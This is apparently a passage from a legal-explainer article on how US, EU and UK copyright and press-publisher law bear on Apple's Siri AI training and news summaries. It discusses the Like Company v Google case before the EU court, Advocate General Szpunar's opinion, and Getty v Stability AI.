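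- A group of YouTube creators accuses Apple of scraping millions of videos for training. Apple wants the court to dismiss the case because the videos were public, according to Chawake (2026), in *Apple's defense in AI lawsuit*. It also argues that the creators relied on the wrong part of the law, as Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA* reported.
- A shareholder is suing Apple's executives and directors, claiming that they knowingly exposed the company to copyright suits, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*.

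None of these cases would decide whether Siri AI can use that day's newspaper to answer a question. But a defeat could make training rights more expensive, which would help publishers whose agreements let Apple train on their work.

### The European Union

EU law gives press publishers a right, separate from ordinary copyright, over the online use of their publications by companies such as Google and Apple. It lasts for two years and doesn't cover links, individual words or "very short extracts". It belongs to publishers established in an EU country, and none of the publishers Apple named in November is from the EU. Some of Apple's partners may qualify through European subsidiaries, and all can still rely on ordinary copyright.

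For training, EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large collections of material. Under this exception, a company may copy works it can lawfully access unless the owner opts out. Applebot-Extended gives websites one way to opt out.

The Hungarian publisher Like Company brought the first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court. One of its sites had reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article, and the publisher sued Google over this kind of use.

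The court's adviser on the case, Maciej Szpunar, published his opinion on 3 November 2026. He thought a chatbot could infringe the publishers' right in two ways, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). It could get an article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, or its answer could reuse the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Repeating only the facts would be allowed.

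Google argued that a publisher implicitly agrees to chatbot use by making its articles free to read. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar rejected this argument and said that paraphrasing doesn't automatically make an answer lawful. Both points matter to Apple, whose crawler treats free pages as available unless the site objects.

Like Company may still lose, because Szpunar thought Gemini's answer probably didn't infringe the publisher's right. The answer described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that held 1,000 cubic metres of water. None of this was in the article, and a full pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres. Under this test, an inaccurate answer can be less likely to infringe than a faithful one, because it copies less of the original.

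*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) concludes that training involves copying but that the exception generally permits it, though Szpunar warned that some of his views on training were provisional because the case didn't depend on them. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), a study funded by Google, argues instead that training isn't copying, and that paraphrased summaries fall outside the publishers' right if they stay within very short extracts.

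The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule. In *Setback for Google*, Kitson (2026) expects that Google could have to pay for publishers' content if the judges follow the opinion. Experts quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE* (2026) predict that chatbot companies will sign licences because they need fresh news.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, is less convinced that a legal right would be enough. He notes that no competition authority has found that publishers can really bargain with these companies. A newspaper may have the right to refuse but depend too much on search traffic to give it up.

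The ruling would have little immediate effect on Apple unless the company launched Siri AI on iPhones in the EU.

### The United Kingdom

British law is more pressing for Apple because Siri AI already works on iPhones in Britain. The country left the EU without adopting the press publishers' right, so publishers there rely mainly on ordinary copyright.

The UK's exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so it wouldn't cover Siri AI. British law does allow "fair dealing" with written work to report current events, usually with credit to the source. A short answer with a clear source link might qualify, but a long summary that replaced the article would be much harder to defend.

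Where a model is trained also matters. In November 2025 the High Court largely rejected a claim by the photo agency Getty Images against the AI company Stability AI. Getty had dropped its main claim over training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. The court also held that the finished model was not an unlawful copy of Getty's pictures, though Getty received permission to appeal on this point. Apple could make a similar argument if it trained its models abroad, but the argument would help less with articles that Siri AI summarises for users in Britain.

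Regulators may give publishers more control without waiting for a copyright ruling. In January 2026 the UK's competition authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their work out of its AI answers without leaving its ordinary search results. The proposal applied only to Google, but a similar rule for Apple would make it easier for publishers to refuse a deal.
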